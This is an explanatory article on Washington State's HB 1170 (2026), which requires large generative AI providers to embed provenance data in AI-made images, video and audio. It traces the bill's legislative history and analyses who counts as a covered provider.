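# Washington State's HB 1170: the 2026 law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio

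## What the law is and the terms it relies on

House Bill 1170 (HB 1170) is a Washington State law on images, video and audio made with generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces new pictures or sound at a user's request. It requires the makers of the most widely used systems to embed data in the files those systems produce, so that people can check whether a picture or recording came from one of those systems. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027.

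The binding text is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026). Its main duty applies to a "covered provider", a person or entity that produces a generative AI system that has over 1,000,000 monthly users and that consumers in Washington can use for personal purposes. When the system creates or materially alters an image, video or audio clip, the provider must include provenance data in the content itself or in the descriptive information stored with it. Provenance data helps someone verify where the content came from, whether it is authentic or how it has changed. The data must let a user assess whether this provider's system made or altered the content, and the provider must use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove or tamper with. The duty to include the data does not cover written text, and it applies only "to the extent commercially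 and technically reasonable".

All of these duties fall on the maker of the system. A person who asks for a picture doesn't have to mark it, and neither does the owner of the website where it is posted, unless that owner is also a covered provider. Under a shorter part of the act, a government agency that offers consumers an AI system to interact with must tell them that they are dealing with AI.

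The word "chapter" has two meanings in citations of the law. Chapter 167, Laws of 2026, identifies the act among the laws of that year's legislative session. The Revised Code of Washington (RCW), the state's compiled statutes, organizes the law in force by subject into titles, which are divided into chapters. HB 1170 adds one new chapter to Title 19, which covers business regulation, and another to Title 42, which covers public officers and agencies. The act doesn't number these chapters because the state's Code Reviser assigns chapter numbers after enactment. The act can therefore be cited reliably by its session-law chapter and its own section numbers.

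### The problem the law addresses

At the signing, Ferguson said he often sees something on his phone and wonders, "Is that AI, or is it real?", as Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*. He called himself "a reasonably discerning person" but still found the question "virtually impossible these days". In the fuller quotation that The Spokesman-Review printed, he added that if an adult in public office struggles, "imagine a teenager". According to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, he also said that clarity about which media are AI-generated would protect Washingtonians against "confusion, deception and misinformation".

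Nickelsburg wrote that Ferguson had asked legislators for HB 1170, but the formal note "by request of Governor Ferguson" appears on a different bill, HB 2225, the Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). Ferguson signed both bills on the same day.

The governor's complaint explains why the law takes the form it does. If people can no longer tell by looking carefully at a picture whether a machine made it, they need other evidence, and HB 1170 puts that evidence in the file.

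The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) includes a staff summary of testimony to the House technology committee and lists two witnesses in support. Supporters argued that popular social media tools work as makers of deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of a person's face, voice or actions. They said these tools can spread disinformation, ruin reputations and cause emotional harm. Representative Clyde Shavers, the bill's lead sponsor, gave a different reason for the bill, saying that people have "a right to know when you are seeing AI content", whatever the content is. His statement appears in the Washington House Democrats' *House Passes Shavers' bill on AI content notification* (2026), released in February while the bill was still in an earlier form.

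An argument from harm supports rules about harmful fabrications, such as forged speeches and fake nudes. An argument from a right to know supports a broader law that also covers harmless pictures, and the enacted duty is closer to this one because it doesn't depend on whether a file deceives or injures anybody. When its system makes a birthday card image, a covered provider has the same duty to include provenance data as it would for a counterfeit news photograph.

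None of these statements measures how often people mistake AI content for the real thing. The Spokesman-Review cited a finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, that 35% of teenagers aged 13 to 18 had been exposed to AI-made content, but being exposed to it doesn't mean being deceived by it. If the figure is based on what teenagers reported, it also leaves out every picture that fooled them completely, which is the case that worried Ferguson.

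### Five terms and one photograph

Suppose a passenger photographs a state ferry leaving Seattle, uploads the photograph to an AI image generator, and asks it to add thick smoke pouring from the car deck. The passenger posts the result, and thousands of people see what looks like a ferry on fire.

Provenance is the history of a piece of content. Someone took the ferry picture with a phone on a certain afternoon, and an image generator later changed it. Provenance data is the part of that history that somebody recorded in a form that travels with the file. The act's definition covers data for verifying the content's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". All three are relevant to the ferry picture, which came from a real camera, was modified by a generator, and is not an authentic view of anything that happened.

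Metadata is information stored with a file but separate from its pixels or sound. The phone will already have written some, such as the time of the photograph, the model of the phone and perhaps the location. The generator can add an entry that names the system and records that it edited the photograph. These entries don't appear in the picture, but anyone can read them by opening the file in suitable software. An earlier version of the bill defined metadata as "structural or descriptive information about data", but the enacted act uses the word without defining it. The act names one example of a technical standard that providers may use, the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which is an open standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits.

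A watermark, in this field, is a signal in the pixels or the sound. It is usually imperceptible, unlike the logo a photo agency stamps across a sample image. To watermark an image, the generator shifts its colour values by tiny amounts, in a pattern that people cannot see but the right software can recognise. Because the pattern is part of the image, it can remain in a copy that has lost its metadata, such as a screenshot.

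A visible label is the simplest of the five. It can be the words "Made with AI" in the corner of the picture or a caption under it, and the audio equivalent is a spoken notice. The earlier version of the bill used "manifest" for marks that a person could easily perceive or recognise, and "latent" for marks that were "present but not manifest". The smoke-covered ferry with a caption has a manifest mark, and the same ferry with only a watermark has a latent one. The Senate removed both terms, and the enacted law does not require a visible label, although Shavers's press release had promised "a clear notice. Every time." A provider can comply by using only data that a casual viewer or listener won't notice.

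A detection tool is software that reads the hidden data in a file and shows whether it includes a given provider's provenance data. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the bill, lists two functions for the tool. It lets the user assess whether the provider's AI system created or altered the content, and it outputs any system provenance data it detects. A relative of someone on the ferry could submit the picture to the generator company's tool and learn within seconds that the company's system had altered it. A rival company's tool might well find nothing, since it checks for the rival's own mark. The enacted act does not require providers to offer a detection tool, because the Senate's amendment removed that duty, according to the Legislature's effect statement for the amendment. Both Axios and Sanford (2026), in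 *Gov. Ferguson signs some of Washington's first AI regulations into law*, nevertheless reported the duty as part of the law.

### A record from the moment of creation, or an estimate afterwards

People also use "AI detector" to mean a classifier, a different kind of software, and confusing the two makes it harder to understand what HB 1170 can do. A classifier looks for statistical differences between real and AI-generated pictures, in texture, lighting or fine noise, rather than for a mark. Its developers train it on large numbers of both kinds of picture. It might score the ferry picture as 80% likely to be AI-generated. It needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator, and it will return a score for any picture, including one from a system that leaves no marks.

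The score is limited because it is inferred from appearance. Ferguson was attempting the same thing on a phone, with less data. The method has difficulty with edited photographs such as the ferry picture, most of which came from a real camera, with only the smoke being synthetic. Newer generators may also leave fewer of the traces that an older classifier learned to recognise.

When most pictures are real, even a fairly accurate classifier wrongly flags many of them as AI-generated. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 pictures come from AI and the classifier is right nine times in ten on both kinds, it flags 90 of the AI pictures and 90 of the 900 real ones. A flagged picture then has an even chance of being real.

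Provenance data is a record of where a file came from. A generator's maker programs it to attach this record as it produces the file, when the origin is certain. Later software only has to find and read the record, without judging the file's appearance. If the record is hard to forge, finding one is strong evidence of the file's origin, far stronger than a classifier's score.

Finding no record, on the other hand, is weak evidence of where a picture came from. The picture may be an untouched photograph, or it may come from a generator that has too few users to fall under the act or whose maker ignored the law. Someone may also have removed the record. A provenance check mostly errs by missing AI content that has no readable mark, whereas a classifier also mislabels some authentic content as AI-generated.

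Governor Ferguson wanted to know, "Is that AI, or is it real?" The data HB 1170 requires would help a user answer the narrower question of whether one particular provider's system created or altered the content. A positive result would answer both questions about the ferry picture, but a negative result would rule out only that provider, and only if the mark would have survived. Checking for the marks of every widely used generator would come closer to answering Ferguson's question, but unmarked content could still be AI-generated.

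Neither method shows whether a picture is truthful. The passenger could have posted the original photograph, made without AI, with a caption falsely saying that the ferry was sinking, and the provenance data would still be correct. A museum might use a generator to show how a steamer looked in 1910, and a mark on that picture would be no reason to distrust it.

### The nine sections of the act

References to the act use section and subsection numbers, so section 2(1) is the first subsection of section 2. In sections 1 to 5, "this chapter" means the new chapter in Title 19, which does not include the rule for government agencies in section 6.

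| Section | Matter | Place in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions of artificial intelligence, covered provider, generative artificial intelligence and provenance data | Title 19 |
| 2 | The duty to include provenance data; resistance to removal and tampering; use of common technical standards; information about individuals; the meaning of "materially altered" | Title 19 |
| 3 | Trade secrets and confidential information; business-to-business uses | Title 19 |
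| 4 | Waivers; enforcement by the attorney general; the link to the Consumer Protection Act, Washington's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices (chapter 19.86 RCW) | Title 19 |
| 5 | Exemptions for certain video game and interactive services, and for systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression | Title 19 |
| 6 | Disclosure by government agencies whose AI systems interact with consumers | Title 42 |
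| 7 | Placement of sections 1 to 5 and 9 in Title 19 | None given |
| 8 | Placement of section 6 in Title 42 | None given |
| 9 | The effective date, 1 February 2027 | Title 19 |

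## How the bill changed between January 2025 and March 2026

The Senate wrote most of the act's nine sections between 24 February and 4 March 2026. For more than a year before that, HB 1170 was a longer and more demanding bill built around a free detection tool, and the House of Representatives passed that version.

The act's full title, Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170, reflects part of this history. A "substitute" is a complete replacement text from a committee, and a bill becomes "engrossed" when a chamber incorporates its floor amendments into the text. In the House, committees rewrote the bill twice and members amended it on the floor. The Senate made larger changes, but they didn't alter the title.

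| Version | Whom it covered | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, January 2025 | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Free detection tool, optional visible label, mandatory hidden mark | None stated |
| First substitute, January 2025 | As in the original, minus government agencies and tribal nations | As in the original | None stated |
| Second substitute, January 2026, and the House-passed bill, February 2026 | Makers that met a computing-power test and had over $500 million in annual revenue | Tool, optional label and hidden mark, in softer terms | 1 January 2028 |
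| Senate environment committee's text, February 2026 | Makers of consumer systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Provenance data in the content | 1 February 2027 |
| Enacted law, March 2026 | Makers of consumer systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users, minus state, local and tribal governments | Provenance data that lets a user assess whether the provider's system made or altered the content | 1 February 2027 |

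### A bill on California's model

Shavers, Taylor and Ryu (2025) prefiled *House Bill 1170* on 6 January 2025 and based its design on SB 942, which California had passed the year before. The bill applied to anyone who made a generative AI system that had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and that the public could access from within Washington.

Such a provider had to offer a free "artificial intelligence detection tool" that let users upload a file or paste in a link. Other software also had to be able to call the tool directly, so that nobody needed to visit the provider's website. The provider could not keep users' files longer than compliance required, and could keep their contact details only if they had sent feedback and agreed to a reply.

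The provider had to offer users a visible label, or manifest disclosure, which they could decline. A hidden mark, or latent disclosure, was compulsory. As far as was feasible and reasonable, the mark had to carry the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date the content was created or altered, and a unique identifier. Both kinds of disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible.

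A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require that company, by contract, to keep the hidden marks working. If the provider learned that the licensee had disabled the marks, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The House technology committee first rewrote the bill on 28 January. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1170* (2025) kept all these duties but excluded government agencies and tribal nations. It also added a cure period. If the attorney general decided a provider could still correct a violation, the office had to send a notice and wait 45 days before suing.

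The committee approved the bill 8 to 5 along party lines, according to *AI Transparency and Disclosure bills advance*, an article by Washington Retail, the state's retail trade association. The association opposed the bill, complaining in *Bad for business* of a "heavy-handed approach" that could stifle innovation. HB 1170 went to the House Rules Committee on 31 January 2025 and got no further that year.

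### The computing-power test

The House revived the bill in January 2026, and the technology committee rewrote it again. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) no longer based coverage on the number of users. It covered a company only if the company had used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, to train a foundation model, a large model on which other systems are built. The company also had to offer the public in Washington a generative system based on that model, and it and its affiliates had to have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year.

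The duties applied only to companies that met every part of this test. An image generator trained with less computing power would have been exempt however many people used it, and so would a hugely popular one from a company with $400 million in revenue. The test identified companies with the means to comply, but it was a poor measure of how many synthetic pictures from a system reached the public. Yet the bill's new statement of findings gave the spread of such content across common platforms as the reason for acting.

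In the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2026), staff compared the new text with the original point by point. Most of the changes made compliance easier:

- Marks had to be "difficult to remove" instead of permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and a hidden mark could qualify by being recoverable.
- A provider was not in violation merely because a mark had disappeared by accident, provided it had used commercially reasonable and industry-accepted measures to preserve it.
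- A tool that a provider had built to satisfy another law would count in Washington if it was reasonably similar.
- Services devoted entirely to online shopping were exempt.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The visible label now had to identify AI-modified as well as AI-generated content, and the bill no longer included the 45-day cure period from the first substitute. The committee also made the attorney general the only party who could sue under the Consumer Protection Act, which the original bill had left open, and renamed the "artificial intelligence detection tool" a "provenance detection tool".

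The committee approved this version 7 to 4 on 16 January. When the House Appropriations Committee took it up ten days later, the only witness was Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association (WTIA), a trade group for the state's technology companies. According to the legislature's report, Harris said that some new definitions would create ambiguity and that the older terms were better. Harris also preferred the enforcement mechanism of earlier versions, which probably meant the cure period.

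### The House floor on 13 February 2026

Representatives filed 20 floor amendments to the second substitute. The House adopted four and rejected 12, and the sponsors withdrew the other four, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (*Informing users when content is developed or modified by artificial intelligence*). Sixteen of the 20 came from Representatives Barnard, Keaton, Penner and Volz, the four members who had voted against the bill in the technology committee.

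Some rejected amendments would have delayed the duties or ended them early. Penner's amendment to the second substitute bill, *2SHB 1170* (2026), would have freed providers from the duties until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a final standard on hidden provenance marks. The amendment set no deadline, so the delay could have been indefinite. Keaton (2026) proposed to end the duties once Congress enacted legislation that "specifically relates to digital content provenance". Under a literal reading, a federal law that only ordered a study of provenance could have ended them.

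Penner also tried to restore the 45-day cure period, using the same wording as the first substitute. Keaton's proposal would have required the attorney general to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the disclosures were technically feasible before suing anyone for omitting them. That is a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require.

Another proposal, from Penner, would have widened the bill by deleting its exclusion for public entities. The state would then have had to comply if one of its systems met the size tests.

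The House also rejected several narrower exceptions. Penner proposed a 12-month exemption for any system labelled "beta", "preview" or "experimental". A company that replaced its model every year and called each one a preview might never have had to comply. Penner also proposed an exception for marks that would interfere with screen readers and other assistive technology. Couture (2026) proposed that marks need not survive substantial editing by a human user. Waters (2026) withdrew a proposal to treat creators as injured under the law if a provider's tool wrongly attributed their work to AI and the provider didn't correct the error within seven days.

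The enacted law still reflects two of the four successful amendments. Barnard (2026) removed television, streaming and film services from the list of exempt products, and Couture added the exemption for systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. The House also adopted Barnard's amendment lifting the licensing duties where a business used a system internally and did not offer it to the public. Volz's amendment changed the disclosure section, which the Senate later deleted.

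The House then passed the bill 56 to 37, with five members excused.

### The arguments over the House bill

Consumer Reports (2026), which supported the bill, told the House technology committee in a letter of 14 January that the bill was similar enough to California's law to create no new obligations for companies operating nationally. It added that the bill would build on provenance standards that major technology companies were already developing voluntarily. The organisation was concerned about deception, and wrote in *CR submits testimony on Washington's AI content identification bill, HB 1170* that consumers increasingly encounter fraud and misinformation made with AI.

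For the same reason, the later removal of the tool requirement saved industry less than it appears. Under the second substitute, a company that had to build a tool for California could have reused it in Washington. The deletion mainly protected such a company from being sued over the tool by Washington's attorney general.

The Senate Environment, Energy and Technology Committee heard the House bill on 20 February. Besides Shavers, its supporters included Carissa Larsen of the Washington State Labor Council, AFL-CIO, and two witnesses from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Staff summarized the supporters' testimony together in the Senate report, without attributing each point. One argument was that the bill would protect workers from digital impersonation, because a deepfake can put someone's job at risk before they can respond. A hidden mark helps in that situation only if somebody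 can check the file quickly, which the free tool in the House bill would have let the worker or the employer do.

Supporters also called the bill ordinary consumer protection. They said it required people to disclose a true fact and left them free to make and post whatever they liked. They thought the technology was ready, since developers already had the necessary tools and had begun to implement California's law. They also argued that bad actors would no longer be able to hide behind the anonymity of algorithms. This argument is weaker, because the hidden mark in the House bill identified the company and its system, and carried personal information only if the user chose to add it. The mark would have exposed a forgery from a marked system without naming the forger.

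WTIA, the Association of Washington Business and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposed the bill at that hearing. The Foundation objected on free speech grounds, while the business groups mainly questioned whether the bill was workable. Witnesses said that the bill relied on undefined terms, that its revised language was ambiguous for companies that deploy AI systems, and that California's version had stalled. Kiowa County Press' *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* reported that Harris had said in January, "There's no single reliable way today to detect AI content across formats."

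The tool in the House bill only had to recognise the provider's own content, so Harris's objection didn't apply to it, though it would be a good objection to a law requiring a universal AI detector. Harris's other point, that people can remove watermarks, did apply to the bill as written. Opponents in the House had argued that relying on watermarks would therefore give users "a false sense of security". That is a real risk if people take a missing mark as proof that a picture is authentic, and a free tool that returned "nothing found" could have encouraged them to.

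### The Senate removes the detection tool

Four days after the hearing, the environment committee approved a striking amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill. The Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* (2026) contains the committee's version. It did not require a detection tool, a visible label or a hidden mark with a list of mandatory facts. It also dropped the legislative findings and the rules on revoking licences.

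The committee replaced them with the act's current duty to include provenance data "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". This qualification applies to the whole duty, whereas the House bill had attached similar ones to particular requirements, such as how hard a mark must be to remove.

The committee also restored the threshold of 1,000,000 monthly users, no longer counting the "visitors" included in the original, and limited it to systems open to consumers for personal use. WTIA had asked the House for the older terms a month earlier. The change gave the association roughly what it wanted, though there is no record of whether the senators made it in response to that request.

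The new text included a notice requirement for government agencies, which led the Association of Washington Cities (AWC) to engage with the bill. The association explained in *AI content bill now includes local government requirements* (2026) that it had not engaged on HB 1170 earlier because nothing in it concerned local government.

Harris returned on 27 February, when the Senate Ways and Means Committee heard the new draft, and this time testified in favour. So did Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a national technology trade group, whom House staff had listed as neither for nor against. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary, supporters liked the draft's focus on large public providers and its "commercially and technically reasonable" standard. They also said that the delayed effective date would give developers time to prepare. The environment committee had in fact brought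 that date forward by eleven months, from 1 January 2028 to 1 February 2027, which companies accepted in return for a much lighter duty.

The remaining complaints came from state agencies. WaTech, the state's information technology agency, said it lacked the resources to meet the technical requirements. It asked for an exemption for state agencies because the environment committee had dropped the House's exclusion for them. The Attorney General's Office wanted the investigative tools and cost recovery that earlier drafts had provided.

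Ways and Means met both requests on 2 March. Its striking amendment excluded state, local and tribal governments from the definition of a covered provider. It replaced the environment committee's enforcement rules, which included penalties of up to $100,000, with enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act. The committee also restored the House's exemptions for video games, online shopping and upscaling, with Barnard's and Couture's changes intact.

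When the bill reached the Senate floor on 4 March, it no longer required a detection tool. It required provenance data but did not expressly require that the data be useful to an ordinary user. Senator Liias's floor amendment to *E2SHB 1170* (2026) added a sentence saying that the data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content. Liias had voted for the environment committee's rewrite as a member of that committee. The new sentence closely follows the House bill's first criterion for the detection tool, which had to allow a user to make the same assessment. The amendment applied this requirement to the data but did not restore the duty to supply software that reads the data.

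### The final votes

The Senate adopted the Ways and Means text with Liias's sentence and passed the bill 46 to 3. Senators Lovelett and Boehnke, who had declined to recommend it in committee, voted for it.

The House agreed to the Senate's version on 11 March by 55 to 38, almost the same margin as in February. According to FastDemocracy's lists of yes votes, 53 of the 56 representatives who voted for the House bill also voted for the Senate version, and two others joined them. The Senate's rewrite, which removed the detection tool, had satisfied the technology industry's main lobbyists and nearly every senator, but it did not win over most of the bill's House opponents. Barnard, Couture, Keaton, Penner and Volz, for example, are on neither list.

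The retailers' association Washington Retail said in *AI bills signed into law as Olympia's focus on artificial intelligence grows* that it had moved from opposition to neutrality after working on the bill with Shavers, the Association of Washington Business, TechNet and WTIA. It cited the final bill's focus on large providers, limits on business-to-business uses and exclusions for certain consumer-facing services. The exclusion for online shops, which matters most directly to retailers, first appeared in the second substitute in January.

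Some accounts left out the Senate's changes. After the Legislature had passed the bill, the law firm Pearl Cohen's summary, *Washington State and Oregon Pass Key AI Bills*, still described the computing-power test, the $500 million revenue threshold and the free detection tool. A company that relied on this summary could wrongly conclude that its revenue was too low for the law to apply.

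## Who counts as a covered provider

Under section 1(2) of the enacted law, whether a company is covered depends on whether it "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system, how many monthly users the system has, and whether consumers in Washington can access it for personal use. Revenue and computing power are not criteria. The meaning of several of these terms is not fully settled.

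### Making a system

"Creates", "codes" and "produces" all describe making something, so an app store that only distributes an image generator is not a covered provider. The maker can be an individual or a company, based anywhere. A student whose free image generator became very popular would qualify on the same terms as Google.

The act is less clear about what a provider must make to be covered, because it defines "generative artificial intelligence" but not a generative AI "system". The original bill, from Shavers and colleagues, defined the system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, including text, that resembles its training data. The enacted definition of generative AI covers only technology that generates images, audio or video, so the law doesn't apply to a text-only chatbot, however many people use it. The missing definition looks like an oversight, because section 6 refers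 to section 1 for the meaning of "artificial intelligence system", but section 1 defines only "artificial intelligence".

Engineers usually distinguish a model from a system. The model is the trained network that turns a request into a picture, and the system is the model plus the app, filters and servers around it. The act doesn't adopt this distinction or any other, which causes problems when one company makes the model and another makes the app, or one model runs inside several products.

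Taken literally, the definition also covers some products that few people would call generators. For example, many navigation apps use machine learning to generate spoken directions, and the most popular have far more than a million users. The recorded testimony on the bill was about deepfakes and fraud, but the act has no exemption that clearly fits spoken directions.

### Where the million users must be

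A hypothetical chatbot called Heron, which also makes pictures, has 12 million monthly users, 5 million of them in the United States. Washington has about 8 million of the country's roughly 340 million people, so if Heron is as popular there as in the rest of the country, it has about 120,000 users in the state. Heron would exceed the law's threshold of 1 million monthly users if users worldwide count, but if only users in Washington count, it would fall short and its maker would have no obligations under the law.

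A million users is ordinary for a worldwide service, but reaching that number in Washington alone would require about one in eight residents to use the system every month.

The act does not specify where the users must be located. Its only geographical phrase follows "publicly accessible" and concerns where people can reach the system, while the user count comes earlier in the sentence with no place attached. The Washington State Legislature's final House report and the law firm Morrison Foerster both paraphrase the definition in this order, with "within Washington" next to the public access requirement. These paraphrases are weak evidence of how to read the definition because they follow its wording so closely that they keep any ambiguity in it.

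The Washington-only user count comes from an effect statement, the list of changes that legislative staff print at the end of an amendment. When the Senate environment committee replaced the bill's text in February 2026, staff wrote that the new version redefined a covered provider as one with more than 1,000,000 monthly users "within Washington". They repeated the line in the effect statement for the Ways and Means amendment, which became the law after one change on the Senate floor.

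*Washington Courts' Use of Legislative History in Statutory Interpretation* (DeForrest, 2014) surveys how much weight the state's judges give to legislative history. Judges begin with the words of the statute and normally turn to its history only when the words are ambiguous or leave the point open. The history is then persuasive but not binding. Courts often compare successive drafts of a bill, but they have been more sceptical of remarks by staff. In *Louisiana-Pacific v. Asarco* (1997), the state supreme court refused to count a staff lawyer's remarks to a committee as legislative history.

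An effect statement deserves more attention than a spoken remark because it is in writing and attached to the amendment. Washington courts have also used staff memoranda and bill reports. Justice Fairhurst, dissenting in *Tobin v. Department of Labor & Industries* (2010), listed "committee staff's explanations of a bill's effects" among the materials that could show what a legislature intended. That phrase describes an effect statement almost exactly.

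This statement is also unreliable. At the end of the Ways and Means amendment, legislative staff listed a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per covered provider. That penalty was in the environment committee's text but not in the Ways and Means text, so staff evidently carried the line over. They also listed only state and local governments as excluded, although the text excludes tribal governments too. If staff copied the penalty without checking it against the new text, they may have done the same with the user count.

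Other documents don't settle whether the users must be in Washington. The legislative staff's analysis of 26 February summarises the definition without giving a location for the users, but then lists "within Washington" among the amendment's effects. The engrossed amendment, the official print of what the Senate adopted, has no effect statement.

The bill's successive drafts support counting users worldwide. The original bill, like the act, put the reference to the state's boundaries after "publicly accessible". When the environment committee returned to that wording, it dropped "visitors" and added the limit to consumers, but still did not tie the count to any place. DeForrest describes a comparable case, *State v. Komok* (1989), about a theft statute that required an "intent to deprive" the owner of property. The state supreme court declined to add the common-law requirement that the thief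 intend to deprive the owner permanently. A company that wanted only its Washington users to count would similarly be asking a court to add words to the act.

The company could argue that the amendment came with the staff's effect statement, and that some senators may have relied on it when they adopted the amendment. It could also argue that supporters of the environment committee's draft had praised its focus on large providers, according to the Washington State Legislature's final Senate report, and that a three-person firm with a million users around the world is hardly large. But a picture made in Ohio can reach a phone in Seattle within seconds, so a system's popularity elsewhere affects what Washingtonians see. The worldwide count is the better reading, and a company in Heron's position would take a serious risk by relying on the effect statement.

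### Which users count, and across which products

Most people who open a chatbot want text. Suppose only 900,000 of Heron's 12 million users make a picture in a given month. Heron is far over the threshold if the system is the whole chatbot, but under it if the system is only the part that makes pictures, even counting users worldwide.

Counting all of Heron's users seems more natural than counting only those who make images. The act counts the users of a system, and to its users Heron is one product with one name and one account. If a single model writes the text and draws the pictures, there may be no separate picture-making part to have users of its own. Counting everyone would also be easier to enforce, because companies tend to announce total users, and it would not oblige Heron's maker to mark text. The definition of generative AI gives some support to the smaller number, because it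 covers only technology that generates images, audio or video, and someone who asks Heron for a soup recipe isn't using it for that.

The act doesn't define "monthly" either. It sets no averaging period and no date for the count, so if an app has 1.4 million users in March and 300,000 in May, it is unclear whether the duty begins in March and lapses in May. The act also doesn't say whether a person with two accounts is one user or two. The deletion of "visitors" suggests that opening the website isn't enough to make someone a user, but a person who makes a picture without registering would seem to be one in the ordinary sense.

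The law firm Summit Law warned that it "remains unclear how users are counted across multi-product ecosystems" and that a company's counts for different products might be added together. The act's wording suggests they would be counted separately, since it requires "a" system with over a million users. The House bill's financial test expressly included affiliates' revenue, but the act has no similar rule for users.

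Suppose, though, that a company runs a photo app with 600,000 users and a greeting-card app with 700,000, both using the same image generator. If the generator is the system, it has up to 1.3 million users, depending on how many people use both apps. If each app is a separate system, neither reaches the threshold. A company could then avoid the law by splitting a popular service into several apps, which gives a court a reason to count the shared generator's users instead.

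It is also unclear whether a company with one product over the threshold must mark content from its other products. Section 2 covers content from "the covered provider's generative artificial intelligence system". Suppose Heron's maker also offers a music generator with 40,000 users. The word "the" most naturally refers to the system that made the company a covered provider, in which case the songs would not need marks. But the phrase could also describe any generative system the company owns. The narrower reading fits the threshold better, because under the broader one, whether a small tool needed marks would depend on what else its owner sold.

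### Open to consumers in Washington

A paid system can still be "publicly accessible". A generator that anyone may use for $10 a month is open to the public in the ordinary sense, but a prototype shown to 200 invited testers is not. The act does not define "consumers" or "personal use", but together the terms distinguish tools that people can use for their own purposes from tools available only through an employer or a commercial contract.

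A maker could try to avoid the law by blocking users in Washington, a practice known as geoblocking. Penner proposed a House amendment stating that a provider unable to comply could do this. The House rejected it, but that probably changes little. If people in Washington cannot reach a system, it isn't publicly accessible there, and its maker has no duty under the definition. DeForrest quotes the state supreme court as "loathe to ascribe any meaning" to a legislature's failure to pass a bill, and a court has no more reason to read meaning into the failure of an amendment to an earlier draft. In practice, people can disguise their location with widely available software, and the act doesn't specify how effective a block has to be.

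The exclusion for governments exempts them only as makers of AI systems. It doesn't exempt a company just because a city uses its consumer image generator, and agencies still have a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The list doesn't mention federal agencies, but constitutional limits on state power over the federal government would make it hard to apply the law to them.

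### The exclusion for dealings between businesses

Section 3(2) exempts "business-to-business uses, sales, licensing, or distribution" of generative AI systems from the law. The House-passed bill instead excluded "systems licensed or sold for business-to-business purposes" from the definition of a covered provider, according to the Washington State Legislature's report on that version. Because the enacted law exempts activities rather than systems, a company that sells the same image generator to households and to advertising agencies can be a covered provider in the household market and exempt from the law in its dealings with the agencies.

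Summit Law described the act's exceptions as narrow and advised companies not to rely on them without clear facts, but the business-to-business exception may be wider than that suggests. An agency could use a business version of a generator to make a video advertisement that millions of people later watch. The agency's licence is plainly a business-to-business dealing, and its work with the generator is probably a business-to-business "use", so the law would not require the maker of the generator to mark the video. The exception probably does not cover a freelance designer who makes a logo with an ordinary consumer account. The designer has a commercial purpose but is using a consumer product on consumer terms, and it would be odd if the maker had to find out why each customer wanted a picture.

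The exclusion could affect the user count too. If a system has 800,000 household users and 400,000 people who use it under their employers' contracts, its maker can argue that a law that doesn't apply to business uses shouldn't count business users. The argument is reasonable, but it might fail because the definition doesn't say to subtract them.

### Is a chatbot an "interactive experience"?

Section 5(1) exempts any product, service, website or application that provides "exclusively video game or interactive experiences". It gives the example of online shopping, where customers browse, choose and buy. A clothing shop's app that generates a picture of a customer wearing a jacket would therefore be exempt if the app is only for shopping.

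A chatbot company could reasonably argue that its product qualifies for the exemption. A chatbot responds to what the user types, which is what people ordinarily mean by "interactive". The exemption is "not limited to" its example, and if choosing products on a web page is an interactive experience, a conversation surely is too. The maker of an image app could argue that its app is "exclusively" interactive because all users do there is describe a picture, look at the result and ask for changes.

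Nearly every consumer generator works this way. If typing a request and getting a picture were enough, the exemption would remove almost every system that the definition covers. Washington judges resist such results. DeForrest cites a 1989 decision in which the supreme court put "the obvious purpose that the legislature was attempting to achieve" above technical rules of interpretation. The neighbouring words also suggest a narrower meaning. "Interactive experiences" appears beside "video game", and until Barnard's amendment the same list included television, streaming and film services. Apart from shopping, which the Legislature added, everything on the list is entertainment.

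People mainly use a game or a shop for what they can do inside it, while an image generator produces a file they can take away and post. The problem of unmarked pictures comes from the second kind of product. A court would probably hold on these grounds that a general chatbot or image app doesn't qualify, although the wording is poor enough that a company could argue otherwise in good faith.

Some products are hard to classify. An app for role-play with a fictional companion is close to a game, but the companion may send realistic "selfies" that the user can save. A game may also let players design and export pictures. The word "exclusively" should count against both products if the pictures are useful outside the game or story, but the act gives no test for deciding whether they are.

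### Upscaling, noise reduction and compression

Section 5(2) exempts systems "used solely for" three technical tasks. Upscaling enlarges a picture and fills in missing detail, noise reduction removes grain or hiss, and compression makes a file smaller. All three can use the same kind of machine learning as an image generator, and an upscaler may have to invent the texture of a face or a brick wall. The exemption depends on how people use the system. A photo editor that sharpens old family pictures and can also insert a missing relative is not used solely for upscaling, so the rest of the act determines which of its edits need marks.

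### Applying the definition to current products

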